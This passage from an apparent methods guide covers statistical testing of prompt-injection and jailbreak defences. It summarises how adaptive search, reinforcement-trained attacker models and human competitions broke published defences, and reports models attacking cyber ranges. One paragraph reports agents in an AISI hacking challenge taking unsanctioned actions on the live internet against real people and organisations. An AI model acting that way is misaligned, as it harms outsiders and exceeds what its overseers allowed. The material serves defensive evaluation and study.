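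The static and search columns use different units, because a search counts as successful if any of its 800 queries works. Some of the rise from 30% to 100% on undefended Gemini therefore comes from having more tries. Comparisons within a column avoid this problem, but the search success rate is at or near 100% for most defences on Gemini. The number of queries needed can still show a defence's effect. Among the scenarios that the search broke, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defence, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard.

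The eighth defence in this group, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. The static template succeeded 35% of the time against ordinary Llama and 5% against MetaSecAlign. The search succeeded 100% of the time against ordinary Llama and 96% against MetaSecAlign.

Nasr and colleagues mainly attacked the other four defences with a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for higher scores. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, an automatically optimised protective prompt. It succeeded in every case they tried against the training methods Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and against Data Sentinel, a detector whose original paper had reported almost no missed attacks. The attacking model failed almost completely against Data Sentinel at first and then improved sharply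 partway through training, so a tester who had stopped early would have concluded that the defence worked.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affects the result. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any description of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Testers should normally give the attacker a description of the defence, because a real attacker may obtain one. Deciding what feedback to give the attacker is harder. The search received the detectors' confidence scores, which an outside attacker might never see, so its success rates may overstate the risk to a system that hides them.

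Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads untrusted data, because attacks on them could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results therefore do not show that every kind of defence fails. The models they attacked are also old now, and newer ones can be harder to break, as Claude Opus 5 was in Anthropic's coding test.

### Comparing four kinds of attacker

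Static lists of attacks, search programs, attacking models and human attackers differ in cost, in how well a tester can repeat the test, and in what it means when they fail to break a defence.

| Attacker | Cost | Repeatability | What a failure to break the defence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static attack set | Low, one run per prompt | Exact, apart from randomness in the target | The defence stops these known attacks |
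| Automated search | Often hundreds of queries per goal | The tester can rerun the program, but results vary | This program found nothing with this feedback and budget |
| Attacking model | Many model calls, sometimes also training | Good while the same model version is available | This model failed, perhaps because the target is more capable |
| Skilled people | Pay or prizes, and a platform for them to use | Poor, because people learn and groups differ | Usually the best evidence of the four, if they had the time and incentive to try hard |

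The categories overlap, since the search program described above used a model to write its attacks. The number of queries needed also varies widely within a category. GCG, an older search method, uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short string of text.

Human attackers are still worth paying for. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and participants beat every challenge. People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. People collectively succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario while the search had one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

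An open competition is less suitable for measuring how much a defence helps. Participants attacked paired challenges with and without a defence, and in many pairs a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence on. For Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the model that much easier to attack. Participants chose how often to try each challenge, and the scoring rewarded them for resubmitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked. The success rate per submission therefore depends partly on how many of these resubmissions each challenge received.

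To measure a defence's effect, the tester should let the attacker adapt separately to the defended and undefended systems, with the same budget for each. If the attacker develops attacks only on the undefended system, the tester credits the defence with stopping attacks that were never adapted to it. If the attacker works only on the defended system and the tester replays those attacks without the defence, the baseline success rate may be too low, because the attacker never looked for easier attacks. A fixed set of known attacks is still useful as a quick first check, since a defence that fails against them needs no further testing.

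### Attacks made for one model

The US government's agent-hijacking study of January 2025 shows how much adapting an attack to a particular model can matter. CAISI tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated workspace, travel, Slack and banking environments. It first fixed bugs in the scenarios and gave the attacker more serious goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger.

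This version of the model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded only 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then developed new attacks for it, using a random subset of the workspace tasks. On workspace tasks they had set aside, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Setting tasks aside matters because an attack can otherwise do well by exploiting details of the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the red-teamers had not designed them for.

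The attacker limits how large an effect a test of a defence can detect. CAISI did not test a separate defence, but even a perfect one could have lowered the success rate by only 11 points with the older attacks, compared with 81 with the new ones.

CAISI also repeated its attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% at one attempt to 80% within 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success at each independent attempt, the rate within 25 attempts would have been almost 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. In CAISI's results by task, the success rate was indeed low for the task of stealing a large amount of data. CAISI recommends looking at tasks separately because an average gives a harmless email the same weight as the theft of a user's files.

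The low success rates in the 2026 prompt injection competition suggest that newer models resist attacks much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Still, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants successfully attacked all 13 models at least once, and that some families of attacks worked across many models and scenarios.

Testers still reuse attacks made for other models. In its browser test of May 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with attacks developed against Opus 4.7. Attacks made for Mythos Preview might have succeeded more often.

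### How capable the attacking model must be

When the attacker is a model, its ability relative to the target's affects the result. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models with four jailbreaking methods. They first retrained the attacking models to remove their refusals, because safety-trained models often decline to write attacks. During an attack, the attacking model saw its earlier prompts, the target's replies and a judge's feedback. The researchers counted an attack as successful on a harmful request if any of up to 25 tries worked, and they used the best of the four methods for each pair.

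They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) )

The logit is the log-odds, so a gap of zero means equal scores and a negative gap means that the target scores higher. The researchers fitted a line for each target. The median line, which leaves out four early Llama models that it fitted poorly, is

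logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The best attacking model in the study scored about 62% on the exam. For an attacker at that level, the formula gives these predictions:

| Target's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 51% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 90% | −1.71 | 2% |

A moderate defence is easiest to detect when the baseline rate is between 30% and 70%. By this formula, that requires a gap between about 0 and 0.95. For a target that scores 80%, the attacker must therefore score between about 80% and 91%. An attacker that scores well below 80% would produce a floor effect.

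The formula is only a rough guide. The four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predict, probably because of their safety training. The attack method also shifts the curve, and a model trained to attack could do better than its exam score predicts. Of the exam's subjects, the social sciences best predicted a model's success as an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion and psychological insight may help, although a correlation cannot establish this.

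They also use the formula to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. The forecast assumes that an exam score of 89.8% adequately represents a person's skill as an attacker and that this skill stays fixed, but people learn from one attack to the next. The 2026 competition casts some doubt on the forecast, because people broke every model and more capable models were not clearly more resistant. But it tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaking, so it does not directly contradict the forecast.

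### What makes an attacker strong

Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, found that a small model was the most successful attacker. Eight models wrote questions about 500 short passages to try to make two Llama models give answers that the passage did not support. Each attacker wrote three questions per passage, which gives 1,500 attempts per target.

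| Attacker | Success against Llama 3.1 8B | Success against Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.27% | 13.00% |
| Qwen2-72B | 6.67% | 7.33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.20% | 2.93% |

Phi-3.5-mini is a small Microsoft model, while the other two have 72 and 70 billion parameters. The difference is too large to be sampling noise, but the judging may have contributed to it. Three models decided by majority vote which answers were unfaithful, and their verdicts agreed poorly with those of a reference model, GPT-4o (an F1 score of 0.325, where 1 is perfect agreement). A question could also lead to an answer judged unfaithful because it was confusing, even if it wasn't a clever attack.

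The two studies also gave their attackers different tasks. Panfilov and colleagues let the attacking model revise its prompts after seeing how the target responded, which probably rewards general ability. Alotaibi and colleagues withheld the target's responses, so each question was a single guess. Unfaithful answers are also not a security failure, so the result does not show that small models are better at prompt injection. Still, it means a tester cannot assume that the largest available model is the strongest attacker.

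The most useful definition of an attacker's strength is how often it succeeds against the defended system, given the access, knowledge and attempts that a real attacker could have. Model size and exam scores can help the tester shortlist attackers. The tester can then run two or three of them in a small pilot, with and without the defence, and use the most successful one for the main test on fresh cases. The tester should also name the less successful attackers in the final results, so that readers know how widely the tester searched.

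### When the model is the intruder

Some security tests use a model to attack a cyber range, a simulated computer network with deliberate weaknesses. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two AISI ranges, one with a 32-step attack on a corporate network and one with a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Models completed more steps when they could process more tokens (words or pieces of words), and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The token limit is therefore part of the attacker's strength, and a tester should keep it the same in every condition.

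AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version of the model had completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10.

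These ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally raise an alarm. They therefore measure the model's ability to attack a weakly protected network. They cannot show how much monitoring or a rapid response would have helped, because no run included either. AISI still described its ranges this way in July 2026, although it plans to add active defences.

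In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, on the same networks with and without defending agents. On the two networks in the table, the attacker had 60 minutes to capture "flags", pieces of data that prove it has broken into a machine.

| Defending agents | Flags captured, 6-machine network | Flags captured, 30-machine network |
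|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The researchers also tried a smaller model, alias2-mini, as the attacker on eight undefended networks. It captured none of the 164 flags, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. If alias2-mini had been the only attacker, every defence would have appeared to block all attacks, but the test could not have shown whether the defences had any effect, because the attacker failed even without them.

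The zeros in the table may overstate how useful the defences are. On the larger network, the agents made every server unreachable by changing the firewall settings. This stops an intruder but may also block legitimate users, which the flag count does not measure.

On two more realistic commercial ranges, the attacker did not have equal time with and without a defender. In one, it eventually took control of 16 machines without a defender and none with one. The undefended result took about 48 hours over several sessions, while the two defended sessions lasted about seven and five hours. In the first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker took control of only three machines. In the other range, it took control of 11 machines in one undefended session and 6 in another, where crashing workstations held it back. It also took control of 6 with Opus 4.6 defending, but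 that attack took about three times as long as the better undefended one, which suggests that the defender at least slowed the attacker down.

A test of defending agents can also vary the attacker's strategy. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) varied it along with user traffic and network layout. Five people with experience of log analysis also tried the defending task, but three faced one attack strategy and two faced another, too few for a firm comparison with the agents.

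An intruding model can also do things the tester never asked for. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of these runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no such actions in the 44 runs with the other five models.

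AISI cautions that its test design contributed to the behaviour. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within the rules. Some agents also reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not fully independent. The 44 clean runs are limited evidence about the other five models, because 44 independent runs would show no unsanctioned action about 28% of the time even if each run had the same 1 in 35 chance of one as GPT-5.6 Sol.

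The choice of models mattered, however, because a test without Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could have recorded no unsanctioned actions. The tester might then have concluded that restricting the agents' internet access was unnecessary.

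## Choosing the number of trials

With 100 emails per condition, a test of the office assistant's filter has about an 89% chance of detecting the halving on the 40% model, a 27% chance on the 10% model and almost no chance on the 1% model. These chances are the test's statistical power. The tester can calculate the power before running the test, or choose the power and calculate how many trials are needed to reach it.

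### The sample-size formula

Suppose that attacks succeed at a rate p₁ without the defence and p₂ with it, and that the tester runs n independent trials in each condition. The standard error of the measured difference is

SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

Even if the defence does nothing, the measured difference will rarely be exactly zero. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference counts as an effect only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When the defence has no effect, this happens by chance 5% of the time.

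If the defence works, the measured difference varies around the true one. In 80% of tests it will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true difference. For 80% power, a result at that point must still be 1.96 standard errors above zero, so the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

p₁ − p₂ = (zα + zβ) × SE

where zα = 1.96 and zβ = 0.84. Substituting the standard error and solving for n gives

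n per condition = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With these settings, the first factor is 7.85. For the filter on the 40% model, the rest of the formula is (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04 = 10, so the tester needs 7.85 × 10 = 78.5, rounded up to 79 trials per condition. The table gives results for other baselines and for weaker and stronger defences, with the larger numbers rounded.

| Baseline rate | Defence stops a quarter of successful attacks | Defence stops half | Defence stops four fifths |
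|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 354 | 79 | 25 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 432 | 135 |
| 1% | 21,800 | 4,670 | 1,460 |
| 0.1% | 220,000 | 47,000 | 14,700 |

For a defence that halves the rate, the formula simplifies to about 47/p₁ − 39. When the baseline rate is low, the tester therefore needs roughly 47 successful attacks in the undefended condition, however many trials that takes. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more trials.

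These numbers are minimums. A slightly different textbook version of the formula gives 82 trials instead of 79 for the 40% model, and the exact test described below needs about 90.

### Putting numbers into the formula

The tester can estimate the baseline from a pilot, but a small pilot leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 5 of 50 pilot attacks succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 1,040 trials per condition at the bottom of the range and 180 at the top. Planning for a baseline towards the lower end is safer.

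The difference used in the formula should be the smallest one that would make the defence worth using. The effect seen in the pilot is a poor substitute, because a pilot can overestimate the effect by chance, which would make the main test too small.

If the budget fixes n, the tester can calculate the smallest effect the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, which tested the prompt warning described earlier, had 24 samples per condition and a baseline of about 50%. By this formula, it could reliably detect only a fall to about 15% or lower.

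*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used the same multiple of 2.8 to test whether further training had changed two models' behaviour. With 35 harmful requests, the test could detect only shifts of at least 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many requests. A better judge would have helped much less, because the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

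### The power of published test suites

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight published test suites to detect a halving of the rate of harmful answers. The calculation assumes a starting rate of 1%, and Kaur simulated 8,000 pairs of results for each suite. The paper gives these figures for four of them:

| Test suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
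|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight suites reached 80%. Kaur used a one-sided test, which can detect only a reduction and needs 3,679 prompts per condition. A two-sided test needs 4,670, as in the table of sample sizes above, but is the better choice for a defence that might also make attacks easier.

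Half of the suites had adequate power at an assumed starting rate of 8%. At that rate, the formula gives 433 prompts per condition for a one-sided test and 550 for a two-sided one, so AdvBench would have enough prompts for the first but slightly too few for the second.

Kaur took the rates from published estimates rather than measuring them on the suites, so the results describe only what a suite of a given size could detect. The suites also measure different things, since XSTest uses safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. A suite that cannot detect a halving may still be large enough to put a useful upper limit on one model's failure rate.

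### Ten runs per condition

Some tests are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. In the network attacks described earlier, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack on the corporate network in three of AISI's ten runs. Suppose a tester adds a defence to that network and sees no successes in ten more runs.

Fisher's exact test calculates how surprising this would be if the defence had no effect. There are three successes among 20 runs, and each would be equally likely to fall in either condition. The chance that all three fall in the undefended runs is

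(10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18) = 0.105

Doubling this to include the equally extreme result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.21, so a useless defence would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

| Successes without the defence | Successes with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.21 |
| 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.09 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.03 |
| 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.01 |
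| 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.06 |

With ten runs per condition, even a defence that stops every attack passes the usual 5% significance threshold only if at least five attacks succeed without it. If the true baseline success rate is 30%, that happens in only 15% of tests. At 60%, the rate AISI measured for the newer version of the model, it happens in 83%. Ten runs can therefore be enough to detect a nearly perfect defence against a strong attacker, but they are seldom enough when the defence or the attacker is weaker.

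*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks that plant instructions in an agent's memory, used 40 runs per condition. It reports that this gave the test a power of only 0.21 to distinguish an attack success rate of 0% from one of 10%. The design still worked because the defences changed the success rate by either at most 2.5 percentage points or at least 97.5. The paper warns that failing to detect a moderate effect is not evidence that there was none.

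### Intervals for small samples

The interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a measured rate relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell-shaped curve. This approximation fails with few trials or a rate close to 0% or 100%. If no attacks succeed, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that attacks can never succeed, even after only ten trials. For the 1% model, a test of 100 emails gives this result 37% of the time.

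Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated results with known true rates. With 100 trials, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer trials. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the measured results, were also too narrow. These figures are averages over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the problem is worse for a defended system with a rate close to zero.

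For a single rate, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate and z is 1.96.

| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% |
| 1 of 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for the difference between two rates. The tester starts by treating every rate as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the rate has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. The tester draws a few thousand rates from each condition's distribution, subtracts them in pairs and uses the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

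The same draws also give the probability that the defence lowers the rate. For the 10% model, with 10 successes in 100 trials without the filter and 5 with it, this probability is about 90%. For 3 of 10 against 0 of 10, it is about 95%, even though Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.21. One reason for the gap is that Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, so its actual false alarm rate is often well below the 5% limit. The Bayesian probability also depends on the starting assumption, and a tester who doubted the defence beforehand would get a lower one. Ten more runs would be worthwhile by either method.

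Miller recommends the ordinary standard error for evaluations in general, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of trials. They do not say exactly how many trials it needs, but the alternatives take only a few lines of code and are no worse in large samples.

### Using the same cases in both conditions

A tester who sends the same emails with and without the filter can compare the results email by email. Suppose the tester sends 200 emails to the 10% model once in each condition.

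| | Succeeds with the filter | Fails with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the filter | 6 | 14 |
| Fails without the filter | 4 | 176 |

The rates are 10% and 5%. If the tester ignores the pairing, the interval for the difference is −0.1 to 10.1 percentage points, which just includes zero.

McNemar's test uses only the 18 emails whose results differ between the conditions. If the filter had no effect, each of these emails would be equally likely to succeed in either condition, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would be 0.03. The paired interval is 0.9 to 9.1 points, so the same runs now provide reasonable evidence that the filter works.

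With many differing cases, the tester can use an approximation given by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of cases that succeed in only one of the two conditions. A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05. The software library described by Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, switches from the exact calculation to this approximation at 25 differing cases.

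The saving from pairing depends on how strongly the two sets of results are correlated. To detect a halving of the attack success rate on the 10% model, the tester needs 432 emails if the results are unrelated and about 227 if the correlation is 0.5. If the filter only turns successes into failures, about 150 are enough. This ideal case is usually out of reach because the model's randomness means that some emails that fail without the filter will succeed with it. Even with ideal pairing, the smaller suites in Kaur's audit would be too small to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, which would take more than 1,200 prompts.

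*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) gives a published example of this kind of planning. It tested a safety layer by comparing how each model handled risky conversations with and without the layer. The researchers chose McNemar's test, 80% power and a smallest effect of 0.20 on Cohen's h, which gave them a sample size of 197 conversations per model. On this scale, a fall from 10% to about 5% and a fall from 50% to 40% are both roughly 0.20. The sample size is right if the paired results have a correlation of about 0.5. If the results were uncorrelated, the researchers would need about twice as many conversations.

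Pairing also works with an adaptive attacker, but trials are then matched by goal or scenario, because the attacker may write a different email for each condition.

A very small p-value does not make up for unrealistic test cases. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026), McNemar's test gave a p-value below 10⁻²⁵ for the improvement from using several layers of defence instead of one. Chance cannot explain that result, but the researchers still planned to have students and teachers check whether their synthetic prompts resembled real ones.

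### More cases or more repeats

The design effect measures how much information a test loses by sending, say, ten emails ten times each instead of a hundred different ones:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ
effective sample size = total runs / design effect

where m is the number of attempts per email and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between emails. If ρ is 0, repeats are as good as new emails. If ρ is 1, every attempt with the same email has the same result and repeats add nothing.

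With ρ = 0.3, the design effect for ten attempts per email is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 runs are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. To detect the filter's effect on the 40% model, the tester needs 79 independent trials per condition. That requires 79 × 3.7, or about 292, runs per condition, which is about 30 emails sent ten times each. Sending the original ten emails more times would not be enough, because their effective sample size stays below 10/ρ, or about 33, regardless of the number of repeats.

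Mustahsan and colleagues measured this correlation, ρ, on two sets of ordinary tasks for AI agents. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests general assistance, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information. Ten attempts at each of ten cases would give as much information as 27 independent runs if ρ were 0.30, and 13 if it were 0.77. Attack results may behave differently, so the tester should estimate ρ from a pilot that repeats each case several times.

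For a fixed number of runs, using as many different cases as possible gives the smallest standard error. Mustahsan and colleagues compare 100 cases run 4 times each with 10 cases run 40 times each. If the variance between cases is five times the variance between runs of the same case, the first design has a 68% lower standard error. Running more repeats is better than adding cases only when new cases are unavailable or expensive.

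The right standard error also depends on what the tester wants to claim. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of the same coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. For a session of four runs per task, the paper estimates that the overall score has a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point across reruns of the same tasks. The simple formula, which treats all 512 runs as independent, gives 1.75 points. For a claim about new tasks of the same kind, the design effect raises the 1.75 points to about 3.0. A tester who wants to know how a defence performs against future attacks needs this larger standard error.

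Miller gives a sample-size formula for tests that use the same cases in both conditions:

n = (zα + zβ)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of cases, K is the number of runs per case in each condition, and δ is the difference to detect. σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances within a case in the two conditions, and ω² is the variance of the true effect across cases. Raising K reduces the contribution of σ₁² and σ₂² but not that of ω². If the filter catches every crude email and no subtle ones, ω² is large, and the tester needs more emails.

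In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, using those 1,980 runs on 1,980 different questions would lower it to 4.2 points.

Different emails can also be too similar to count as independent. If a tester makes 25 variations of each of four emails, the 100 variations form four clusters. Kaur calculates that with clusters of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. In Kaplan's test, most questions had six paraphrases. Kaplan treated each question as one independent unit and calculated intervals by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

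More cases from the same source also cannot show how a defence performs on cases from other sources. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) proves a version of this for rankings of AI agents. If some models do unusually well on a particular benchmark, adding tasks from that benchmark will never remove the distortion in the ranking, but spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks will reduce it. When testing a filter, 500 emails from five independent authors would usually be better evidence than 500 from one.

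### A hundred attempts per case

On the 1% model, about 63% of 100-attempt campaigns succeed without the filter and 39% with it, so the sample-size formula gives only 65 campaigns per condition. That looks like far less testing than 4,670 single attempts.

But 65 campaigns of 100 attempts are 6,500 attempts. If the attacker stops after the first success, a campaign takes 63 attempts on average without the filter and 79 with it. The total for both conditions is then about 9,250 attempts, only about 1% fewer than the 9,340 in the test with single attempts, even though the campaigns make the effect look larger.

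They do require fewer test cases, 65 emails instead of 4,670, but only if the emails are about equally likely to succeed. If a few emails account for most of the successes, as a few scenarios did in Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, most campaigns will have the same result with and without the filter.

The tester should record every attempt, because the share of goals achieved at least once is not enough to work out how often single attempts succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests, without any special attack. When the answers were judged by hand, about 42% of the requests had received at least one harmful answer. If every request was equally likely to get a harmful answer, about 0.5% of answers were harmful. But the same 42% could come from 21 requests that the model often answered and 29 that it always refused.

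### Whether a defence helps one model more than another

A developer may want to know whether the filter helps one target model more than another. The quantity to estimate is then the difference between two effects, which statisticians call an interaction. It involves four measured rates, one with and one without the defence for each model, and all four contribute to the standard error:

n per condition = (zα + zβ)² × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four conditions] / (difference between the effects)²

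When the four rates have similar variances, the sum of the variances is twice as large as for a single effect, so detecting an interaction as large as that effect takes about twice as many trials per condition. There are also four conditions instead of two, so the total number of runs is about four times as large. The examples below use two models, each with a baseline of 40%.

| True effect of the filter | Difference to detect | Trials per condition | Total runs |
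|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% on one model (second model not tested) | 20 points | 79 | 158 |
| 40% to 20% on one model, none on the other | 20 points | 173 | 692 |
| 40% to 20% on one model, 40% to 30% on the other | 10 points | 668 | 2,672 |

The last row is more realistic because a defence that helps one model will often help another somewhat less. The test in that row takes 17 times as many runs as the test on a single model.

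An interaction in percentage points can be easy to detect even when it reflects only the models' different baselines. The filter halves the rate on both the 40% and 1% models, which is a drop of 20 percentage points on the first and 0.5 on the second, and 86 trials per condition are enough to detect that difference.

To test whether the filter stops a smaller share of attacks on the stronger model, the tester has to compare the two models' ratios of attack success rate with the filter to the rate without it. In the formula, (1 − p)/p replaces each p(1 − p), and the difference between the natural logarithms of the two ratios replaces the difference between the effects. Suppose the filter stops half of the successful attacks on the 40% model but only a quarter of those on the 10% model. Detecting this difference takes about 1,280 trials per condition, or more than 5,000 runs in total.

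Published tests are often too small to compare effects between models. Anthropic's browser test of late 2025, with about 2,700 attempts per condition, had at least 80% power only when the effects differed by 3.2 points or more. The measured difference in effect between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 was 2.7 points.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests Spotlighting on several models against injections that tamper with the user's task. The defence lowered the attack success rate from 11.1% to 8.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 23.2% to 22.1% on DeepSeek V3.1, while the rate on Kimi K2.5 went from 17.4% to 17.5%. Spotlighting appears to have helped most on Sonnet 4.5, which was already the most resistant of the three models. If the measured rates are the true ones, detecting the 3-point effect on Sonnet 4.5 would take about 1,500 independent attacks per condition. Showing that this effect was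 larger than the 1.1-point effect on DeepSeek would take about 11,400 per condition. Using the same attacks in every condition would reduce both numbers.

Comparing many models and defences also produces more false alarms. Testing four useless filters on three models involves 12 comparisons. If these are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will show an apparent effect at the 5% level. Correcting for the number of comparisons can matter even in a very large test. In a ranking of nine models on 14,042 exam questions, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant after a correction for all 36 possible comparisons.

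The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For 12 comparisons, zα rises from 1.96 to 2.87, and the number of trials needed to detect the filter's effect on the 40% model rises from 79 to 138 per condition.

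## Checking that the defence caused the difference

A test with enough trials can show that a difference between two conditions is too large to be chance, but not that the defence caused it. Suppose attacks on the office assistant succeed 40% of the time without the filter and 20% of the time with it, over 1,000 emails per condition. The 95% interval for the difference is 16 to 24 percentage points. The filter may have lowered the success rate only by crashing the assistant on half of the emails, or the developer may have updated the test software between the two runs and caused the drop that way.

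Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence means the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The earlier comparison of one attempt with the best of 392 fails this condition however many trials the tester runs. Measurement validity means each measured rate accurately reflects the quantity it stands for. A test's software, judge, treatment of failed runs or choice of attacks can make its measurements invalid.

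### Incidental settings of the test software

An agent receives its tools as a list, and the test software sets the order. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) found that this order can change the result of an attack. They used Agent Security Bench (ASB), a public set of simulated attacks on agents. In each of the 400 cases they ran, the agent had two legitimate tools and one from the attacker, and the attack succeeded if the agent called the attacker's tool.

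ASB stores the tool names in a Python set, a collection with no fixed order. Python arranges the set using a number called the hash seed, which it normally picks at random each time a program starts. The seed therefore determines whether the model sees the attacker's tool first, second or last.

The researchers ran seven open models with randomness off. Two runs with the same seed gave identical results in all 400 cases. When they changed only the seed, up to 17% of the results changed on Llama 3.1 8B, the most affected model. On the other six models, 2.3% to 9.5% of the results changed on average. The attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points on any model, because some attacks began to succeed while others began to fail.

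Tool order explains all of these changes. In 5,439 comparisons, two seeds produced the same tool order for a case, and the result was the same every time.

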